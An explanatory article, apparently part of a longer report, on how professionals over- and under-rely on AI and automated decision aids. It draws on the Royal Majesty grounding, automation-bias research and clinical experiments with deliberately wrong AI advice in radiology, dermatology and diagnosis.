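# How People Use and Misuse AI Decision Aids in Aviation, Medicine and Other Safety-Critical Work

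## What counts as a failure when a person works with an AI decision aid?

An AI decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction, warning or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Radiologists use such aids to find tumours in scans, and pilots can use them to choose a route. The person can fail by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. Researchers studied both mistakes long before today's AI systems, in people who worked with autopilots, alarms and process controllers. Most of the concern is about safety-critical industries. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines these as industries where a failure may kill or seriously injure people, or seriously harm the environment or property.

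### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from the shoal. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers were misled by a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver and an autopilot, which were automation that followed fixed rules, not AI. The case is still a good starting point because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, documented what the equipment displayed and how each officer responded.

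According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna separated about 52 minutes after the ship left port. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading with no correction for wind or current. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters DR and SOL on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. So the autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest, and the map on the console showed the ship on its planned track.

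Nobody noticed for more than 34 hours. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plot was bound to agree with the map. An alarm for bad position data compared the GPS position with one that the autopilot calculated separately. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same speed and heading, so the positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. The ship also carried Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, which showed the correct position where the ship ran aground. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had made a deliberate cross-check.

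Near land the officers had other evidence. The chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and he later said the displays had made confirmation seem unnecessary. The second officer took over at 20:00, and soon after 20:30 his lookouts reported high red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see. He never saw the next buoy, but at about 21:45 he told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Some time after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but took no action.

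The NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance on the automated features as part of the probable cause, and described the officers as "sailing the map display". It included the training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction in the same finding. The installer had never connected the GPS receiver to a loud external alarm, although it had a switch for one, and the ship's owner had not bought the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The officers also had some reason to trust the GPS, which had worked reliably for three and a half years.

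### Trust and reliance

The overreliance that the NTSB described was the officers' behaviour, which is separate from how they felt about the GPS. Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance in *Trust in Automation*, a review whose definitions are still in use. They define trust as the attitude that a system or another person will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

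Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. They also define resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity, which is whether that trust attaches to a particular function or mode. These two terms describe the Royal Majesty case better than overtrust does. The officers' confidence suited a GPS receiver in contact with its satellites, but they did not notice that the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which did not warrant the same confidence. A user's trust in an aid can therefore be about right on average but far too high when the aid fails.

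### Four outcomes and two error rates

For any single piece of advice there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Raees and Papangelis use over-reliance and under-reliance in this sense. Appropriate reliance as a skill, in the definition they adopt, is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Each kind of failure has a simple rate:

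- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice given
- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice given

In an invented example, an aid sorts 100 scans into "suspicious" and "clear" and gets 90 of them right. A radiologist rejects 9 of the 90 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 10%, and follows 6 of the 10 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 60%. The radiologist agrees with the aid on 87 of the 100 scans (81 right and 6 wrong), but that total alone is not enough to calculate either rate.

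The radiologist in this example gets 85 answers correct, by following the aid in 81 cases where it was right and overruling it in 4 where it was wrong. A colleague who accepted every answer without looking would get 90 correct, but with an over-reliance rate of 100%. Raees and Papangelis likewise point out that a person who merely goes along with a very accurate system may perform well without relying on it appropriately. Whether this matters in practice depends on what the ten errors are. If they are missed cancers, a hospital that pays the colleague to check the aid gets no protection against them.

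The table also has to cover cases where a monitoring system raises no alarm. The absence of an alarm is in effect advice to do nothing, and that advice can be wrong, as it was when the position alarm on the Royal Majesty stayed silent.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit to AI

Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from research on automation in the 1990s. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (overreliance on it) from disuse (neglect or underuse). They wrote that misuse can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which designers cause when they ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, an alarm that catches every fault and goes off wrongly in 1% of the other cases will produce about ten false alarms for each true one. Users who learn to ignore such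 an alarm are usually right to do so, but they will also ignore the true one. Disuse also occurs without alarms. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the possible benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for decisions by designers and managers to automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. The unconnected alarm and missing training on the Royal Majesty come close to that description. The term is useful because the two error rates measure only what the user did, and people who did not use the aid may have contributed to the failure.

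Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the biased decisions more closely and called the phenomenon automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues describe it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people wait for the aid to prompt them and stop looking for themselves. They put pilots of aircraft with computerised displays through flight scenarios in which the pilots could make two kinds of mistake. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when they follow a wrong directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

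*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested whether people miss things just as they would without automation. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, and the others had only the map and the gauges. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

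Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, an over-reliance rate of about 65%, although a glance at an instrument they knew to be accurate would have shown that each was wrong.

Participants with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, the losses would cancel the gains once it failed on roughly one event in five. The participants were undergraduates with ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for airline crews. The comparison on identical events does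 show that the aid caused the extra omissions.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Explicit warnings about both kinds of error helped a little. Students who received them followed 2.59 of six wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary instructions, but they made just as many omission errors. A plausible reason is that users can check a directive when it appears but have no such cue when the aid gives no alert.

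Automation bias overlaps with complacency, the habit of monitoring a system too little because it usually works. The Royal Majesty's autopilot manual warned of this, and the NTSB cited Mosier and Skitka's work when it explained the officers' behaviour. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), an article on the ethics of the subject, distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, users follow the system's cues, or its lack of them, without consulting evidence within easy reach. This resembles complacency and plausibly counts as negligence. In the strong form, users know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. The officers who copied coordinates from the GPS screen and overlooked the letters DR fit the weak form. The second officer, who had contrary evidence from a missing buoy and repeated lookout reports, seems closer to the strong form, though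 nobody can say how much weight he gave those reports at the time.

None of these definitions depends on how the aid works internally, and researchers have applied them to AI with little change. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use "automation bias" to mean over-relying on an automated system even when other information contradicts it, and warn that it can erode a user's meaningful control over an AI system. Conti and Romeo (2025) reviewed the evidence on automation bias in people who make decisions together with AI.

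The user's situation has changed more than the terms have. The ship's receiver detected its own fault and marked its data as invalid, but an AI system that misreads a scan has no such fault to detect. Bach and colleagues note that the output of AI systems is rarely completely accurate, that the accuracy often changes over a system's life, and that errors are hard to trace through its workings. Skitka's students also had gauges that were always right, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading usually has the same ambiguous image to go back to. This makes it harder to say when following wrong advice was a lapse and when it was a reasonable mistake.

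### Seven factors

If people over-rely in some settings and under-rely in others, something about the settings must differ. Bach and colleagues, three of whom work at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, looked for the factors that influence how people interact with AI in safety-critical industries. They searched four databases, found 640 articles and kept the 24 that involved real users and a concrete AI system or proof of concept in such an industry. They identified seven factors, which fall under five headings: the user, the interface, the output, the explanation and the conditions of use. The last column of the table applies the factors to the NTSB's findings on the Royal Majesty, a comparison that Bach and colleagues do not make.

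| Factor, with an example from the review | Heading | Counterpart on the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| User characteristics (personality) | User | Trained officers with at least eight years at sea |
| User perceptions and attitudes (biases) | User | Officers believed the GPS was superior to the other position instruments |
| User expectations and experience (a mismatch between them) | User | The second officer had learned the system on the job, in routine conditions |
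| AI interface and features (interactive design) | Interface | The warning was a few small letters on a screen in another area of the bridge |
| AI output (perceived accuracy) | Output | A precise and plausible position that was 17 miles out |
| Explainability and interpretability (level of detail, user understanding) | Explanation | The console did not indicate that the positions came from dead reckoning |
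| Usage of AI (differences between environments) | Conditions of use | An uneventful passage in good visibility |

An accident from 1995 provides an example for every row of the table, which suggests that the factors are not specific to AI. The list does not show how much each factor matters, because Bach and colleagues only grouped the themes they found in the articles. The factors also interact. In *Unpacking Human-AI interaction (HAII) in safety-critical industries*, a summary of an earlier version of the review, Bach (2023) expects more detail about the reasons for an output to improve users' perceptions of the system. Better perceptions could lead users to reject good advice less often, accept bad advice more often, or both.

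The evidence behind the list is thin in places. Of the 24 articles, 17 come from healthcare. The other seven cover all remaining fields, including construction, highway maintenance, automated driving and rescue drones, so a claim about any one of these may rest on a single study. The articles appeared between 2019 and 2023, before general-purpose language models came into wide professional use.

Hardly any of the systems were mature, either. Bach and colleagues graded them on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation). The original studies did not grade the systems, so the reviewers used their own judgement and chose the lower level when in doubt. Sixteen of the 24 systems had not got past a proof of concept or a laboratory test. None reached level 9, and four reached level 8: a chatbot for hazard awareness on construction sites,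 a social robot that leads older people through exercises, a self-diagnosis program for patients, and a calculator that recommends how many units of red blood cells to transfuse. Only the calculator advises a clinician on treatment.

The reviewers also looked for factors that influenced the interaction as a whole, which the studies measured mostly through users' own reports. A factor can therefore be on the list because it changed how people felt about an aid, even if no study counted how often they followed wrong advice.

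## How often do professionals follow wrong advice, and do they decide better with AI than without it?

The studies behind the seven factors mostly recorded what users thought of AI systems. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to measuring the two error rates, because the researchers knew which advice was wrong and recorded how doctors and nurses responded to the advice. These figures may not hold for pilots or air traffic controllers, who use different aids under different time pressure.

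### Wrong advice from language models

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

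Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a single error because they include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, the adjusted loss is about 28 points on each case with an error. Under the same assumption, the physicians still chose the right diagnosis in roughly six out of ten flawed cases. Some may never have seen the wrong advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

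The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice. It had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. The review also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may be how doctors ordinarily take advice when they are unsure.

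*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by the physician Brian Hudes, describes a 2026 preprint in which researchers gave 225 physicians written cases with AI advice attached. The cases came from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injuries and similar conditions. When the researchers deliberately steered the advice toward a harmful choice, physicians made that kind of choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation.

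Sound advice may itself have prevented some harmful choices, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how physicians decide without help. Physicians avoided the harmful option about half the time, although hardly anyone realised that the advice had been tampered with. A doctor can reject a recommendation as bad medicine without suspecting tampering. Unlike the errors in this advice, ordinary AI errors are not deliberately aimed at a harmful option.

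Nurses and physicians accepted wrong advice at a similar rate in a small study from October 2026. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 self-identified registered nurses and 9 self-identified physicians through an online survey panel. Each judged 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 50%, and rejected 112 of 680 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 16.5%. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the over-reliance rate may be slightly too low and the under-reliance rate slightly too high.

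Participants in that study had good reason to become suspicious of the AI, because more than half of its recommendations were wrong and they learned after every case whether it had been right. They did use some judgement, making the right call in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation.

Wrong advice does not make professionals less accurate in every experiment. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes one in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Laypeople given the same kind of advice became about 21% less accurate.

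### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that 223 dermatologists hardly used the AI's advice. The researchers collected the data in 2023, mostly from members of the German dermatologists' professional association. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could then revise their own. The researchers made the advice wrong for 5 randomly chosen lesions and told participants that the AI was about 80% accurate.

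| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The dermatologists rejected most of the wrong advice that contradicted them, but they also ignored nine out of ten chances to correct a mistake. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 79%.

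The scoring somewhat understates how much the dermatologists responded to the AI's advice. Küper and colleagues counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 45 to 58 after the AI correctly indicated a malignant lesion was still counted as wrong. Still, a small gain fits earlier evidence. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that AI improved diagnosis by clinicians at every level of training but helped dermatologists least.

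The table also shows that the simple over-reliance rate includes errors people had already made before they saw the advice. The dermatologists ended up with the wrong answer in 625 of the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong (56%), but in 543 of those cases they had been wrong before they saw the advice. They changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it in only 82 cases. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask participants for their own diagnosis first, so it's impossible to tell how many of the 374 errors participants accepted were ones they would have made anyway.

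### Average results with and without AI

On average, clinicians decide better with AI than without it, which makes over-reliance and under-reliance less worrying. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times by the physician Rajiva Gupta, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which AI support raised clinicians' performance by seven percentage points. But only a minority of the human-AI teams did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone, and some did worse.

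Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. This is a harder test than beating the unaided person. For example, if a doctor scores 70% alone and 77% with an AI that scores 85% by itself, the doctor has improved, but the pair still scores eight percentage points lower than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues had found this shortfall in 2024, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with AI systems much weaker than today's. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, working together helped when people were better than the AI and gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. People may still have done better with the AI than without it.

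In the best-known medical example, also from 2024, Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to work through complex written cases, half with conventional resources alone and half with GPT-4 as well. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

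Sánchez found no other randomised trial of this kind of open-ended diagnosis, but some later trials of related tasks had more favourable results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits when physicians have had AI training or when the workflow is designed for collaboration. The 2024 result therefore does not establish a fixed limit on what doctors can gain from a language model.

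The strongest evidence of benefit in real care comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. Gommers and colleagues published the completed trial in January 2026, and Sánchez presents its results alongside earlier analyses. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

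A screening test can appear to do well by finding harmless tumours while missing dangerous ones, so the trial also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. These rates showed that AI support was no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it was better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, so we can't tell from its results how a radiologist responds to a particular wrong prompt. But any over-reliance was not enough to cancel the benefit. AI also helped in two colonoscopy trials. An AI that marks possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

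In a 2026 trial in Kenya, which Gupta also cites, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. Perhaps many patients would have received the same treatment with either diagnosis, or could not get the treatment they needed. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest reduction.

### Why a useful tool still causes new errors

An aid corrects some mistakes that its user would have made alone and introduces others that the user would have avoided. Average accuracy rises whenever the corrections outnumber the new mistakes:

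Change in accuracy = (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) ÷ all cases

In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists changed 142 answers from wrong to right and 88 from right to wrong after seeing the AI's advice. The difference, 54 out of 5,352, is the gain of one percentage point, which alone doesn't show that any correct answers were lost. Skitka's students showed the same pattern, with larger numbers of both corrections and new errors.

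In medicine, the patients who benefit from AI are usually not the ones harmed by it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, who interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors, but its rates can illustrate the trade-off.

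Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers. At the rates in that study, readers would find about 4 of the 10 unmarked cancers with the AI and 7 without it. Overall detection would still improve if the AI's marks helped readers find more than 3 additional cancers among the other 90. The programme would then be right to adopt the tool, although women whose cancers the AI misses would be more likely to go undiagnosed than without it.

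The losses may also fall mainly on the hardest cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Using the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that the AI's recommendations would have led to better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared, and the AI may even have been worse than the doctors, when patients had abnormal results in many organ systems or when the plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors tend to want advice most in such cases.

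### Should people stop overriding a more accurate AI?

epocrates summarises a medical version of the argument that users can only worsen the decisions of an AI more accurate than they are. The evidence offered is that clinicians are sometimes poor judges of when to trust a model, that aversion to algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice, most strongly among experts, and the 92% that GPT-4 scored alone. As models improve, they are more accurate than their users on more and more tests. Gupta cites a 2026 study in which an autonomous system called MIRA reached a diagnostic accuracy of 87.8% across 311 simulated patient records, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

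However, the conclusion does not follow from the premise alone. Overrides raise accuracy if they fix more answers than they spoil. If an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, its user can spoil 90 answers but fix only 10, so the user must fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil right ones. A doctor who fixes 6 of the 10 wrong answers and spoils 2 of the 90 right ones would reach 94% accuracy with the AI, even if the doctor would score only 75% working alone. The doctor needs to recognise the AI's errors, and an average score does not measure that ability.

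Three experiments allow a comparison. Their scores measure different things, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Task and measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions: share classified correctly | 64% | 79% | 65% |
| Written diagnostic cases: median reasoning score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Complex sepsis cases: share of best treatment choices | 47% | 32% | 56% |

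The argument against overriding the AI fits the dermatologists well. Their AI was right 19 times for every 5 times it was wrong, so to match its accuracy they had to correct its wrong answers at 3.8 times the rate at which they spoiled its right ones. They ended up with the right answer in 44% of the cases where the AI was wrong and the wrong answer in 30% of the cases where it was right, a ratio of only about 1.5. The argument also fits the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues, who would have scored higher by submitting GPT-4's answers.

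The sepsis figures come from a second part of the work by Sivaraman and colleagues, an experiment with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. The physicians chose treatments for up to six complex cases based on real patients. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance, without seeing the AI's output. Nobody planted errors in the advice, but the AI was weak on these cases, so physicians had good reason to override it. Always following its recommendation would have produced one of the best options in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose one of the best options in 56.3%.

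Those physicians may also have benefited from the AI, but this is less certain. Unaided physicians chose a best option in 47.1% of decisions, nine points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians given advice in two other formats, which listed several options to consider or to avoid, did about as well as unaided physicians. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of complementarity.

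Many of the physicians followed part of the recommendation and changed the rest, for instance by keeping the recommended amount of fluid but changing the drug. When the recommendation was poor, physicians whose plans were one step away from it chose a best option far more often than those whose plans were further away. Someone who counted only acceptances and overrides would record all of these adapted plans as rejections and conclude that the advice had no influence.

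The argument against overriding the AI holds when the AI is more accurate on the cases at hand and the user can't tell which of its answers are wrong. A high average score does not guarantee either condition. The sepsis AI had looked better than doctors across thousands of patients but still gave poor advice in complex cases. If a hospital had banned overrides because of that average, it would have lost the physicians' corrections where they were most useful.

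The argument also assumes that an AI will perform in use as it did in testing. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual clinicians could hardly have worked this out, because they saw one alert at a time. But a hospital that recorded their disagreements with the system would have had some warning, which is why Sánchez proposes testing override rates as a safety indicator.

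Accuracy scores also don't measure how harmful each mistake is. They usually count a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as one error each, although most patients would not consider them equal. A doctor who overrides an AI to order an extra scan may be making a sensible choice even if it lowers the accuracy score. Doctors may also have information that the AI lacks. The sepsis cases included findings from physical examinations and scans that the AI had not used, which may partly explain why the physicians could improve on its recommendations.

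Finally, a person offers some protection when the advice is badly wrong. In the neurocritical experiment, physicians made a harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions, while a system that carried out the same advice automatically would presumably have done so every time. This protection is still too weak for a hospital to depend on.

### What planted errors can show about practice

Researchers plant errors to isolate the effect of the advice. If they randomly choose who receives a wrong recommendation, they can attribute the difference in decisions to it. They also know the right answer from the start. They could not ethically do the same with real patients, and they might need thousands of cases to find enough natural errors.

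The experiments do not show how often AI errors lead to wrong decisions in hospitals, because the AI advice in them was wrong more often than most hospitals would knowingly accept. It was wrong in 50% of cases for the misled group in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, 52% of cases in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, 21% of the cases that the dermatologists saw, and 30% of the test cases in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience.

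Estimating the effect in practice requires the AI's real error rate. Suppose an AI is wrong in 4 out of 100 cases and doctors follow half of its wrong advice. They would agree with the AI on 2 wrong decisions per 100 cases, some of which they would have made without it. Colleagues, pharmacists or later test results might catch some of these errors before they harmed a patient. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the same 50% rate produced about 26 wrong decisions per 100 cases because much more of the advice was wrong.

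The rate might be higher or lower than 50% in a real clinic. Participants who keep seeing errors may become more careful than doctors whose AI has worked well for months, in which case the experiments would understate over-reliance. But participants could also follow bad advice more readily than they would at work, because they can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and nobody suffers if they are wrong.

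Küper and colleagues also chose at random which lesions the AI would get wrong, so it failed on easy lesions as well as hard ones. A real AI probably fails more often on cases that are hard for doctors too, and those errors would be harder to catch. The sepsis experiment avoided this problem by using a real model's recommendations, but it still relied on written cases and a panel's ratings instead of patients' outcomes.

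Studies would be more useful if they tested the same users with AI of varying quality. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a proposal to evaluate people and algorithms together, across good, mediocre and poor AI performance. A hospital could then compare its own system's error rate with the results and estimate whether its doctors would get more cases right with the AI than without it.

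## Which users are most easily misled, and how does repeated use change them?

One radiologist can accept a wrong suggestion that another, reading the same scan, overrules. Experience explains part of the difference. The evidence on attitudes, confidence and personality is more limited. Users may also change as they keep working with an aid.

### Experienced and inexperienced readers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

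| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were correct, so a department that reviewed only those cases would not have learned which readers were vulnerable. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

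According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. The very experienced group may have been better at resisting wrong advice, or just better at reading those 12 mammograms.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on 20 brain scans. Each read every scan once with the AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless.

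Without AI, the three inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 harmless spots as certainly clear of aneurysms, but they rated only 7 that way when the AI had marked them. The three very experienced readers rated 19 as clear both with and without AI. The AI also helped the inexperienced readers most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with AI. The very experienced readers had little to gain in accuracy, but they read the scans about a quarter faster with AI. With only three readers at each level, one unusually credulous or careful person could have shifted the results.

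### Why novices can gain most and lose most

A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose a user working alone is right in a share *p* of cases, the AI is right in a share *q*, and the user switches to the AI's answer in a share *s* of the cases where they disagree. Suppose also that the user can't tell right advice from wrong, and that the user and the AI make their mistakes independently. Then:

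- Gain in accuracy when the advice is right = *s* × (1 − *p*)
- Loss in accuracy when the advice is wrong = *s* × *p*
- Overall change in accuracy = *s* × (*q* − *p*)

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a novice who is right 60% of the time and switches to the AI's answer in 70% of disagreements would gain 28 percentage points in accuracy when the advice is right and lose 42 when it is wrong, for an overall gain of 21. An expert who is right 80% of the time and switches in 30% of disagreements would gain 6 points when the advice is right and lose 24 when it is wrong, for an overall gain of 3.

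Novices gain more from right advice partly because they have more mistakes to correct. But they also have fewer right answers to lose, so if they lose more from wrong advice, it must be because they switch to the AI's answer more often. Switching often is sensible for someone who knows that the AI is usually better, and it raises accuracy as long as *q* is higher than *p*, but it harms patients when the novice gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

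The calculation leaves out the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which experience ought to improve. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish experiment on ear infections, allows a rough check of whether it does. In the experiment, 259 primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed all 21 photographs of eardrums alone, then diagnosed them again with suggestions that the researchers had invented and presented as AI output. The suggestions were right for 18 photographs and wrong for 3.

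| Clinical experience | Correct on the 18 photographs, alone → with right advice | Correct on the 3 photographs, alone → with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

In Hedman and colleagues' study, wrong suggestions lowered the most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three photographs by 20 percentage points, slightly more than they lowered the students'. This contradicts the paper's claim, based on an index of automation bias, that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors.

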